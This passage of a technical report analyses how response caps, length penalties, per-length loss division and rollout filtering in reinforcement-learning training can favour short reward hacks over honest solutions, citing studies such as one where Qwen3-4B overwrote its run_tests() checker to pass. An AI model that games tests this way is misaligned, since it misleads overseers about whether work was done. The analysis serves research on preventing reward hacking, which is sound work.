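$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here *L*max is the hard cap, 20,480 tokens, and *L*cache is the length of the zone before the cap where the length penalty grows, 4,096 tokens. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens get no length penalty. A correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct response that finishes just before the cap scores about 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. A response that hits the cap without an answer scores −2. In the published experiments, this term was added after filtering and a separate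 change to the update rule, and it raised the score from 38% to 41%.

The gradual zone gives the model a reason to finish slightly earlier, and correct solutions in it still earn something. The −2 matters more for the comparison with a short hack. With these rewards, the hack in the running example averages 0, while honest attempts average 0.2 if they finish and −2 if they don't. Honest attempts therefore fall behind once fewer than 91% of them finish, compared with 83% under a plain cap. Deductions inside the zone would raise that threshold a little further. But the zone also gives attempts room beyond the expected length, so more of them finish. Which effect is larger depends on how many long attempts end within the 4,096 extra tokens.

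Wang, Yu and colleagues protect parts of a response instead of the whole. Their method splits the chain of thought into steps at blank lines. In failed responses, it sets the advantage to zero for the 30% of steps to which the model assigned the highest average probability, and in correct responses it does the same for the 30% with the lowest. Average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks was 54.5%, about a point above plain GRPO with the same cap, and responses were about 10% shorter. If the group also contained a hack that passed, the truncated responses would still have a reward of 0 and lower the average. The hack would therefore keep most of its positive advantage, and truncated honest work would lose only part of its penalty.

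### When masking empties the batch

Masking works well only if few responses hit the cap. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, describes a run in which a common setting for masking truncated responses stopped learning. Many responses were long for good reasons and regularly hit the cap, so the setting discarded most of the batch and left too few attempts in each group to differ in reward. Advantages went to zero and the reward stayed flat, with nothing in the loss to explain why. In response, Verma raised the cap so that the long responses could finish. This is one person's report, and it doesn't give what share of responses were truncated.

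If eight honest attempts finish and each has a 60% chance of passing, 98% of groups contain at least one pass and one failure. If only two finish, 48% of groups do, and if only one finishes, none do.

Masking truncated responses is riskier when it removes much of a batch and the environment can be hacked, because hacks finish before the cap and stay in the batch. If a tenth of the rollouts are hacks and four fifths of the honest attempts hit the cap, hacks make up 36% of the responses that remain. On tasks where no honest attempt finishes, only hacks remain. Comparing them with each other does not make hacking more common on those tasks, but it makes the hack more reliable by reinforcing successful hacks over failed ones.

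Raising the cap, as Verma did, avoids this trade-off but takes more computing time, so many developers raise it in stages. *MiniMax-M1* raised the cap based partly on whether the longest 1% of responses were approaching it. He et al. compared a run capped at 16,000 tokens throughout with one capped at 8,000 for the first 540 steps and 16,000 after that. Both reached about 60% on the 2024 AIME, and the staged run took roughly 100 fewer hours to train. The early truncation did no lasting harm to honest reasoning. The harm may last if a hack becomes dominant during the first stage, because few honest attempts may remain to compare it with when the cap rises.

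### A hacking environment with a fixed cap

No published experiment appears to have varied only the cap and counted the hacks, so the claim that caps favor hacks is derived from the reward arithmetic and has not yet been tested. The closest studies, by He and colleagues and by Wang, Yu and colleagues, measured accuracy and length.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces a coding environment that could support such a test. In it, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solves medium and hard LeetCode problems and can overwrite the tests that evaluate it. The checker calls a function named `run_tests()`, and if the model's code defines its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the real one. The prompt mentions the function's name but not that the model can replace it.

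In the initial experiments, the researchers trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps, using 16 responses per problem. They turned thinking mode off and capped responses at 1,536 tokens. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. It began exploiting the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it hacked on about 79% of held-out problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the tests. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

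All runs used the same cap, so they can't directly show its effect, but it was probably not the main cause of the hacking. With thinking off, responses consist mostly of code, and the researchers called one run unusual because its average length rose above 1,000 tokens, which suggests that typical responses were well below the cap. Pass rates explain the hacking well enough. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the training problems, while a fake test function can pass every time, so the hack earned roughly five times as much reward even before accounting for truncation. The 14% of responses that contained both a correct solution and a fake test function were, if anything, longer than honest ones. In some runs the model later stopped including the correct solution, which would have shortened its responses, but the reward was the same either way.

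To test the effect of the cap, researchers would need several runs that differ only in the cap, on tasks where honest work starts with a modest lead, as in the running example. If the derivation is right, hacking should take over in the runs where the share of correct solutions lost to truncation exceeds that lead, and the other runs should stay mostly honest. The researchers would also have to record where in each response the hack begins, because a cap low enough to cut off honest solutions would also cut off any hack that comes after a long search.

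## Length penalties

A length penalty lowers the reward as a response grows, so an honest solution can earn less than a short hack even if it finishes far below the response cap. A cap alone changes the reward only for attempts that reach it. DAPO's soft overlong punishment combines the two with a length penalty that begins only near the cap.

Developers add length penalties mainly to save computing time. Reinforcement learning tends to make reasoning models write more, and each extra token costs money in training and in use. Much of the extra text seems unnecessary, a problem researchers call overthinking. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used an average of 5,560 tokens per answer on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and notes that ordinary language models can solve many such problems in fewer than 1,000. *BlueLM-2.5-3B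 Technical Report* (2025) describes using a length penalty to train a version of a 3-billion-parameter model that writes briefly enough to run on users' own devices.

### How developers charge for length

The simplest penalty charges every response for every token:

$$R(y) = r - \gamma |y|$$

A per-token length penalty makes the reward *r* − γ|*y*|, where *r* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, |*y*| is the length of the response in tokens, and γ is the penalty per token. Some developers penalize only the length above a set limit. *ARCHER* (2026), a method for training small models to use a calculator, subtracts λ × max(0, (*T* − *T*max)/*T*max) from the total reward, where *T* is the length of the attempt, *T*max is the limit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both penalties apply to failures as well as successes, so a short wrong answer can score better than a long one, and a model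 that can't solve a task does best by giving up quickly.

To avoid this, many developers charge only correct responses:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma |y| & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A short wrong answer no longer gets a higher reward than a long one, but a correct response longer than 1/γ tokens gets a lower reward than a wrong answer.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the report on a reasoning model from the company Moonshot AI, instead scale the length reward to the group of responses that the model samples for the same task. If *L*min and *L*max are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group, the length reward is

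$$R_{\text{len}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - \dfrac{|y| - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}} & \text{if correct} \\[2ex] \min\left(0,\; 0.5 - \dfrac{|y| - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}\right) & \text{if incorrect} \end{cases}$$

This term is added to the reward for correctness. The shortest correct response gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. Incorrect responses get no bonus for being short but lose up to 0.5 for being long. With the term at full weight, the longest correct response still scores 0.5, more than any incorrect one. Du and colleagues phase in the penalty with a warm-up instead of applying it from the start.

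A hard target length needs no price at all. Hou and colleagues cut each response at a limit *L* and check what remains:

$$R(y; L) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To shorten the reasoning, developers can set a response cap well below the model's usual length and tighten it in stages, for example from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. They can also state the limit in the prompt.

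Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, object that a hard limit treats a long correct solution as if it were wrong. Their method, LASER, allows responses of up to 16,384 tokens and adds a bonus of 0.5 to each correct response that stays within a target length, such as 4,096 tokens. A correct response that exceeds the target loses only the bonus.

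### The break-even price

All of these formulas count a response as correct if the checker accepts it, so a hack that passes counts as correct and is penalized for only 100 tokens. Penalizing only correct responses keeps the model from learning to fail quickly, but it does not exclude hacks.

With the pass rates and lengths of the running example, and if every response pays, honest attempts and hacks earn the same when

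$$0.6 - 4000\gamma = 0.5 - 100\gamma, \quad \text{so} \quad \gamma = \frac{0.1}{3900} \approx 0.000026$$

If only correct responses pay, the condition is

$$0.6(1 - 4000\gamma) = 0.5(1 - 100\gamma), \quad \text{so} \quad \gamma = \frac{0.1}{2350} \approx 0.000043$$

The hack earns more than the honest solution when the length penalty exceeds these thresholds. The second threshold is higher because the 40% of honest attempts that fail are no longer penalized for their length. At that threshold, a correct honest solution loses about 17% of its reward. A length cap that cuts off 17% of honest attempts has the same effect.

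The 4,000 tokens are the median length, but the average penalty depends on the mean. If the lengths follow the lognormal distribution assumed for the cap, the mean is about 7,200 tokens, and the break-even penalties fall to about 0.000014 and 0.000023 per token. A developer who sets the penalty based on a typical response would therefore underestimate how much it reduces the average reward for honest solutions.

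The other forms of penalty also have break-even points. In the table, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect answer gets 0, and Kimi's length reward has full weight.

| Penalty | A pass earns | A fail earns | The hack pulls ahead when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on every response | 1 − γ × length | −γ × length | γ is above 0.000026 |
| Charge on correct responses | 1 − γ × length | 0 | γ is above 0.000043 |
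| Kimi k1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0 | honest attempts lie more than a quarter of the way from the group's shortest response to its longest |
| ThinkPrune | 1 within the limit, 0 beyond it | 0 | fewer than 83% of honest attempts fit the limit |
| LASER | 1.5 within the target, 1 beyond it | 0 | fewer than 50% of honest attempts fit the target |

LASER is much more lenient than a hard limit of the same length, but the running example is exactly at its break-even point when the target is 4,000 tokens.

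The Kimi formula scores each response's length relative to the others in its group. Three correct honest responses of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens get length rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5 on their own. If a 100-token hack joins the group, it becomes the shortest response, and their rewards change to −0.09, −0.30 and −0.50. The hack gets +0.5 if it passes.

### One hack and one solution in a group of eight

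Peng and colleagues give two reasons why simple length penalties damage reasoning models, and both also affect the competition between hacks and honest work. They call the first baseline dilution. Suppose *n* of the *G* responses in a group are correct, with an average length of *L̄*, and only correct responses pay. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct response is

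$$A_i = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(|y_i| - \frac{n}{G}\bar{L}\right)$$

Wrong responses contribute zeros to the group average, so the last bracket compares the response's length with only a fraction of the average correct length. If a quarter of the group is correct, the penalty applies to every token of a correct response beyond a quarter of the average correct length, so it affects even correct solutions of ordinary length.

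For example, a group of eight responses might contain one passing hack of 100 tokens, one correct honest solution of 4,000 tokens and six failures. The average length of the two passing responses is 2,050 tokens, but the formula compares each response with a quarter of that, or about 510 tokens.

| Price per token (γ) | Reward, hack | Reward, honest solution | Advantage, hack | Advantage, honest solution | Advantage, each failure |
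|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.60 | +0.79 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.00025 | 0.975 | 0 | +0.85 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

At the higher penalty rate, the honest solution earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, and training makes it less probable. Its advantage turns negative at a rate of about 0.000215, when its reward is still 0.14. If the hack had failed too, the honest solution would have kept a positive advantage until its reward reached zero.

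Peng and colleagues remove the dilution by comparing the lengths of correct responses only with each other. In this example, with a penalty of 0.0001 per token, that would raise the honest solution's advantage from 0.40 to 0.56 and the hack's from 0.79 to 0.95. Training would be less likely to discourage the honest solution, but correcting the baseline can't remove the hack's lead, which stays at 0.39 because it equals the penalty per token times the 3,900-token difference in length.

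Their other objection, which they call difficulty-penalty mismatch, is that a single per-token penalty can't suit problems of different difficulty. Hard problems need long solutions, so a fixed penalty most reduces the reward for the solutions that are hardest to find. On easy problems, the same penalty may be too weak to remove redundant text. Hacks make this worse, since a hack that overwrites a test file is about as short on a hard problem as on an easy one. If a harder task needs 12,000 tokens for an honest solution and the pass rates are unchanged, the break-even penalty for correct responses drops from 0.000043 to 0.000014 per token.

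### Lost accuracy is not yet hacking

Peng and colleagues compared several ways of training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the model trained without a length penalty averaged 1,921 tokens per response and solved 85.1% of the problems. With a linear penalty, it averaged 421 tokens and solved 76.1%, below the 81.2% it solved before this training. The comparison is inexact because the run with the penalty used GRPO, while the run without it used RLOO, a related method that scores each response against the average of the others in its group. The change of method alone is unlikely to explain the 78% drop in length, though.

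Problem difficulty doesn't quite explain the loss. Accuracy fell by 9 points on GSM8K, the easiest of the four benchmarks, and by less than 2 on each of the others, including the 2025 AIME. The model had trained only on competition problems, so it seems to have learned brevity there and then shortened its answers to simple questions too far. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with another group-based length reward. Their models wrote overly concise answers, particularly to simple questions, and training accuracy at first fell while total reward rose.

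None of this is reward hacking in the sense used here. The checker compared final answers with reference answers, so a model that wrote 421 tokens and got the answer wrong earned nothing for correctness. The model got a few more answers wrong in exchange for shorter right ones, a trade the reward encouraged. Liu and colleagues call their case reward hacking because the model exploited the length term. The distinction matters for detection because lost accuracy lowers the pass rate, while a successful hack raises it.

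A length penalty can also shorten a model's reasoning so much that the reward falls. *Kevin* (2025), a project on writing fast code for graphics processors, added Kimi's length penalty when training a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. After 10 training steps the model no longer wrote a chain of thought, and the training reward collapsed. The model had lost the reasoning it needed to pass, and nothing suggests that it found a shortcut.

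Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, found conditions that cause such a collapse. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model under a 4,000-token target, once on problems it had solved more than half the time and once on the rest. Training on the easy problems shortened responses smoothly, and performance on hard competition problems held up. Training on the hard problems made the model's output erratic, its responses shrank prematurely, and its scores dropped on several benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to a lack of correct responses, which leaves length as the main thing training can optimize. On tasks where honest attempts rarely pass, a hack may be the only short response that earns a reward.

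Wu and colleagues also tried leaving all incorrect responses out of the update, so training only reinforced short correct responses and discouraged long correct ones. After about 400 steps the model stopped reasoning altogether, which they call the short-is-correct trap. In an environment with a hack, the same setting would also stop failed hacks from counting against hacking, so hacking's lower pass rate would matter much less.

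Responses can also become very short when the reward doesn't penalise length. In the clearest case, the model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* cut its output to nine tokens while its reward recovered. The reward gave 3 points for the right label, −3 for the wrong one, and up to 1 more for the required format, regardless of length. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model that decided whether content broke a policy. When only the correct label was rewarded, the explanations the model wrote before answering "true" or "false" shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, often with little content. The researchers responded by changing how the update weighs long and short responses, since dividing a response's loss by its length can itself favour short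 ones.

In both cases the model could apparently reach the right label without writing out its reasons, so the reasoning earned no extra reward. A length penalty would also have discouraged reasoning and probably caused the collapse sooner, but the collapse happened without one.

The forecasting researchers then tried the opposite, a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters. The model repeated three or four sentences and then gave its label. Training the model first on a small set of worked examples of reasoning worked better. The model then kept writing coherent arguments under one training method, but under another it still shortened them over time. Eventually it justified its choice by claiming that one idea was more recent, even when neither description contained a date. Both versions predicted the better idea 71.4% of the time, so the outcome reward gave no basis for distinguishing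 them.

### Penalties that adapt

The case for length penalties is that much of what reasoning models write is unnecessary. Hou and colleagues cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 10,355 to 3,574 tokens in three stages, and its accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. The larger QwQ-32B, which had already received more reinforcement learning, went from 8,763 to 4,494 tokens and lost about three percentage points of accuracy.

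These results depend on when training stops. When Liu and colleagues applied a similar hard limit of 4,096 tokens to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, its responses shrank to 1,646 tokens and its accuracy fell from 56.9% to 49.4%. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the choice of checkpoint, because Hou and colleagues kept only checkpoints whose accuracy on older competition problems had fallen by no more than a tenth.

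If honest solutions get shorter without getting worse, hacks lose some of their advantage. Suppose honest attempts in the running example shrank by the same proportion as in *ThinkPrune*, to about 1,400 tokens, and still passed 60% of the time. The break-even per-token penalty on correct responses would then be about 0.00013, three times higher than before. But if the pass rate fell below 50% while the attempts were shrinking, the hack would earn more reward at any penalty. Wu and colleagues found that length falls first and accuracy recovers later, so this risk is probably greatest early in training. Kimi's warm-up also helps here because it gives the model time to become good at honest solutions before their length is penalized.

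Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with length penalties of different kinds and strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length, in both mathematics and code. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with responses of about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and its responses were more than 12,000 tokens long. When responses were longer, a model's most common answer was right on more problems, but individual responses differed from that answer more often, and training rewards individual responses.

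The more successful penalties adjust to the task. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes methods that change the strength of the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy, and others that reward brevity only when every response to a problem is correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that adding a length penalty to the task reward lowered the task reward at every penalty strength tested, while multiplying the task reward by a length factor let it keep improving. With pass-or-fail rewards, a failed response still earns zero after multiplication, however short it is.

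LASER-D, a later version of LASER, sorts problems into easy, medium and hard by how many rollouts pass, and adjusts a separate target length for each group during training. LASER-D and a close variant raised the small model's score on the 2024 AIME by 6.1 points and cut token use by 63%.

Peng and colleagues compare lengths only among correct responses, rescale the result to between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the group's pass rate, so the penalty almost vanishes on problems that the model rarely solves. Their model solved 85.0% of GSM8K, about the same as without a penalty, and used 1,211 tokens, 37% fewer. Scaling by the pass rate helped considerably on hard problems: the model scored 26.5% on the 2025 AIME with it and 21.9% without it. Comparing lengths only among correct responses mainly made the answers shorter. Without this restriction, the AIME score was 25.4% and responses were about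 1,500 tokens longer.

In the group of eight with one hack and one honest solution, this method would clearly improve on a linear length penalty. With a penalty strength of 0.3, one of the values Peng and colleagues tested, the hack's advantage would be about +0.89 and the honest solution's +0.82. A correct solution would still earn a high reward even if it were ten times as long.

The protection is weakest on tasks that the model reliably solves honestly. Suppose all eight rollouts pass, seven of them honest solutions of 4,000 tokens and one a hack. Without a penalty, every advantage would be zero and training would favour neither the hack nor the honest solutions. With this method, the hack gets an advantage of about +0.16 and each honest solution gets about −0.02. A length penalty therefore reduces accuracy least on easy tasks, but on those tasks it can also be the only source of a reward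 difference between a hack and an honest solution, and that difference favours the hack.

Hacks also distort the measure of difficulty. If honest attempts pass a hard task 10% of the time, the penalty is weak. If half of the rollouts then become hacks with a 50% chance of passing, the group's pass rate rises to 30% and the penalty triples, although the task is no easier to solve honestly. In LASER-D, enough passing hacks could similarly move a hard problem into an easier class with a shorter target. To prevent this, a developer would have to measure difficulty with a check that the model can't game, but could then use that check as the reward.

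### Hacks that a length penalty discourages

Length penalties can also counter reward hacking when the hack is longer than the honest answer. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names the emotions in a video learned to list many emotion words, because the scoring ignored synonyms and each extra word was another chance to match the reference. The developers multiplied the reward by a factor that falls as the list grows beyond the reference's length. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a similar penalty against padded lists of medical answers.

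*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compares training with and without a length penalty on general tasks. Without the penalty, the model's final answers grew rapidly while its chain of thought stayed about the same length, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking by padding. With the penalty, the chain of thought and final answers grew together, and the final answers were shorter than without it.

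That comparison concerns padding, and no published study appears to have trained the same model with and without a length penalty and counted how often it hardcoded outputs or overwrote tests. The break-even penalties above therefore remain predictions. Researchers could test them with runs that differ only in the penalty per token. The LeetCode environment in which Qwen3-4B learned to replace `run_tests()` would need changes for this test, because the model learns the hack there even without a length penalty. Even unchanged, it could reveal a smaller effect, since a penalty per token would reward the model for dropping the correct solutions that it sometimes wrote alongside its fake test function.

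## Loss averaging, discarded rollouts and other hidden preferences for short responses

Training can favor short responses even when the reward has no length penalty. The training software has to average the update over tokens, discard responses it can't use and choose which finished rollouts go into the next batch. At each of these steps, a short response can gain more influence than a long one that earned the same reward.

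### Dividing by the length of the response

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the basic policy gradient from the goal of maximising expected reward. It multiplies a rollout's reward by a sum with one term for each token. Nothing divides the sum, so a token in a 4,000-token response counts as much as a token in a 100-token response with the same reward. GRPO's loss instead averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Leaving aside the clipping that limits how far one update can go, the update is

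$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t})$$

Here ∇log π(*y*ᵢ,ₜ) is the change to the model that would make token *t* of response *i* more probable, and *A*ᵢ/|*y*ᵢ|, the advantage divided by the response's length, is the weight on that change.

Suppose the hack in the running example and an honest solution of 4,000 tokens pass in the same group, each with an advantage of +0.75. Dividing by length gives each of the hack's 100 tokens a weight of 0.0075 and each token of the honest solution a weight of 0.00019, one fortieth as much. The weights add up to 0.75 for both responses, but each attempt has only one token at the point where the model starts either on the problem or on the hack, and the hack's token there counts 40 times as much. The earlier calculations gave every rollout the same weight at this point, as the undivided sum does.

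Dividing by length also affects which kind of hack becomes more common. A model that writes 4,000 tokens of search and then hacks earns the same reward as one that hacks immediately, but its response is 41 times as long. If hacks earn more than the group's average, GRPO reinforces the immediate hack 41 times as strongly per token, so the model learns to skip the search even without a cap or a length penalty.

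### Short failures and the pass rate

Failed hacks are also short, so dividing the loss by response length penalizes each token of a failed 100-token hack 40 times as heavily as each token of a failed 4,000-token attempt. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reward per token for a correct answer and the penalty per token for a wrong one both shrink as the answer gets longer.

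They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Under GRPO, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers first got shorter and then grew substantially. When the model trained only on its correct answers, neither kind changed much in length. This suggests that training on wrong answers causes the growth, but both versions divided the loss by answer length, so the comparison can't show whether that division is responsible. The model trained only on correct answers also solved fewer problems (53.6% against 71.4%), so its wrong answers came from a different mix of problems.

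Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that training shortens responses when most are correct and lengthens them when most are wrong. This would hold if every response carried the same weight, but GRPO's advantages largely offset the effect by giving the successes in each group as much total weight as the failures. If short and long attempts pass equally often, the extra reinforcement of short successes and the extra punishment of short failures therefore cancel on average, whatever the pass rate. Liu, Yin and colleagues also consider the bias in GRPO minor.

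In the running example, giving hack tokens more weight favours hacking only if hacks pass more often than the group as a whole. Without a cap, and with equal numbers of hacks and honest attempts, hacks average 0.05 below the group's mean reward and honest attempts 0.05 above it. If a hack token has a weight of 40 and an honest token a weight of 1, the push towards honest work at the fork is 40 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 2.05, compared with 0.10 if both had a weight of 1. With a cap of 4,000 tokens and a reward of 0 for truncated responses, hacks average 0.10 above the mean, and the same weighting raises the push towards hacking from 0.20 to about 4.

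In both cases, the division makes the push about 20 times stronger relative to the rest of the update, without changing its direction. Under GRPO, a hack therefore spreads faster if it beats the group's pass rate and dies out faster if it falls short.

Dividing by length also reduces the penalty for truncation. Under the 4,000-token cap, honest attempts average an advantage of +0.20 if they finish and −0.40 if they don't. If the finished ones average 2,000 tokens, these advantages become +0.0001 and −0.0001 per token and cancel at the fork. The hack's +0.10 becomes +0.001 per token, so training still shifts the model towards hacking.

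### Other ways of averaging

When the balance between successes and failures breaks down, dividing by length can favour a hack that passes less often than honest work. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that stabilises the training of mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parts. It keeps the division by length but uses one ratio for the whole response, instead of one per token, to measure how far the model has moved since writing it. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction, clipping removes all of the response's tokens from the update. In Liu, Yin and colleagues' settings, the ratio could rise by 0.25% for a success before clipping but fall by only 0.2% for a failure. They argue that successes therefore dominate the update and make responses shorter and shorter.

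To test this, they used each loss to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images, keeping everything else constant. Responses got longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO, although average scores on six benchmarks were almost the same (44.0 and 43.6). The tasks also affected length, since responses got longer even under GSPO when the researchers mixed in mathematics problems that needed more reasoning.

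LUSPO, an alternative to GSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. With LUSPO, a 7-billion-parameter text model averaged 3,940 tokens per response on validation problems, compared with 2,611 under GSPO. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model averaged 11,014 tokens instead of 6,757, and scored 76.3% on the 2025 AIME instead of 59.2%.

If failures dropped out of the update altogether, the division would give the hack in the running example about 33 times as much reinforcement at the fork as the honest path, despite the hack's lower pass rate. Without the division, the honest path would still receive more.

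Two older variants of GRPO also avoid the preference for short responses. Dr. GRPO divides every response's loss by the same constant. DAPO adds up the loss over the tokens of all responses and divides by the total number of tokens. The table compares the losses without clipping. For a group with one passing 100-token hack and seven failed honest attempts of 4,000 tokens each, the last column gives the hack's share of the total absolute weight on tokens.

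| Loss | What divides the advantage | Weight of a hack token relative to a token of a passing 4,000-token solution | Hack's share of the group's total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The response's own length | 40 | 50% |
| GSPO | The response's own length | 40 | 50% |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | 1 | 2.4% |
| DAPO | The total length of all responses | 1 | 2.4% |
| LUSPO | Nothing | 1 | 2.4% |

A rare hack would probably spread more slowly under the last three losses, because the tokens of the failed honest attempts dominate the update. But none of these losses changes which responses earn a reward, so the hack still gets the largest advantage in the group and the honest attempts still get negative ones. The fake `run_tests()` that Qwen3-4B learned to write could pass far more often than the model's honest solutions, so it would have been favored under all five losses.

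### Discarding a response because of one token

Some training systems discard responses because the model that wrote them doesn't quite match the model being trained. The software that generates responses rounds numbers differently from the software that trains on them, and the trainer may have updated the model since the response was written. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts and change its probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

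Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the classical bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the response's length. For a response of 4,096 tokens and a per-token divergence of 0.0001, the bound is 1,677, although the largest possible reward is 1. They propose dropping the whole response if the two models' predictions diverge by more than a threshold at any single token.

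The threshold is the same at every length, but a longer response has more tokens that can exceed it. If each token does so independently with probability *p*, a response of *T* tokens survives with probability

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}$$

At *p* = 0.0001, the filter keeps a 100-token hack 99% of the time, a 4,000-token solution 67% of the time and a 16,000-token solution 20% of the time. Li, Liu and colleagues derive this bias but don't report the lengths of the responses their filter dropped, so its size in practice is uncertain. Real mismatches may cluster in a few responses, which would let more long responses through.

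Unlike a truncated response with a reward of 0, a dropped response adds nothing to the update. If the drops are unrelated to correctness, they weaken the honest attempts' effect on the update but don't reverse it. The damage is greatest when success is rare. If only one honest attempt in a group passes, and it takes 16,000 tokens, the filter has an 80% chance of removing it, compared with a 1% chance for a passing hack.

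Li, Liu and colleagues recommend checking that the filter accepts more than 70% of responses. In a batch with equal numbers of hacks and 4,000-token honest attempts, it would accept 83% and pass this check, despite rejecting a third of the honest attempts. A developer would have to track acceptance separately by length to notice the rejections.

Their length-neutral correction judges a response by its average mismatch instead of its worst token. The simpler version, the sequence-error ratio, keeps a response if

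$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\rho_t-1| \le \delta$$

where ρₜ is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability when the response was written, and δ is a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. A second version gives less weight to mismatches near the end of a response, because fewer later tokens depend on them. The simple average slightly favours long responses, since it varies less over more tokens.

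Averaging can hide a severe mismatch, however. A token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001 adds only 0.01 to the average of a 100-token response and 0.00025 to that of a 4,000-token response, so both responses would pass a filter on the average. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, a filter on the average divergence and one on the worst token each kept training stable when their thresholds were strict. With looser thresholds, each filter failed alone, but the two worked together. Combining them brings back some of the preference for short responses, because the combination includes the worst-token filter.

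### Taking the first rollouts to finish

*APRIL* (2025) and many newer systems are designed to keep the hardware busy instead of waiting for the slowest rollouts in a batch. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a project that trains a model for machine-learning engineering, cut the average training step from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes by running generation and training independently. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), each rollout goes to the trainer as soon as it finishes, and the trainer builds its batch from the next rollouts to arrive.

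Short rollouts arrive first, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that they dominate the initial training batches. In the running example, suppose that 1,000 workers each generate one rollout at a time, that half of all attempts are hacks, and that every honest attempt takes 4,000 tokens. Each worker finishes one hack on average before completing its first honest attempt, so roughly the first 1,000 rollouts to reach the trainer are all hacks. After that, hacks settle at about half of the arrivals, matching their share of attempts.

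The remedies aim at this start-up phase. DeepSeek's system can discard short samples that return early and limit how many rollouts from each dataset run at once. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that first-come batches could create a false link between length and reward. Its system generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, sorts them into bins by length and draws one from each bin. If the bins' length limits were fixed, however, short hacks could appear in every batch even while they were rare.

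*VenusRL* (2026) argues that even a scheduler that favours quick rollouts doesn't delay long ones indefinitely. Its system limits how old a rollout may be, which also limits how many can be in progress at once. Short rollouts can overtake a long one for a while, but these limits prevent new ones from replacing them endlessly as they finish.

This argument assumes that the long rollout eventually gets used. An age limit that discards old rollouts can make the temporary preference last. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a long rollout can look old because the trainer updated the model several times while the rollout was being written. If each update takes as long as writing 1,000 tokens, a 4,000-token solution spans about four updates and a 100-token hack at most one. A limit of one update would remove the honest solutions and keep the hacks. Solar Open 2 discards fewer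 long rollouts by masking the old part and training on the rest, provided that enough of the rollout is recent.

Whether hacks can reach the trainer before honest attempts at the same task also depends on how the workers group the rollouts they send. *Frontis-MA1* sends complete groups, so a hack arrives no earlier than the slowest honest attempt in its group. A group of only passing hacks would arrive early, but its advantages would all be zero.

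*Frontis-MA1* also measured whether quick tasks crowd out slow ones. In two runs, the number of training steps per task stayed within two steps of the median. This suggests that tasks stayed balanced in those runs, but it doesn't show whether short rollouts of the same task are overrepresented.

### A group that cancels its slowest member

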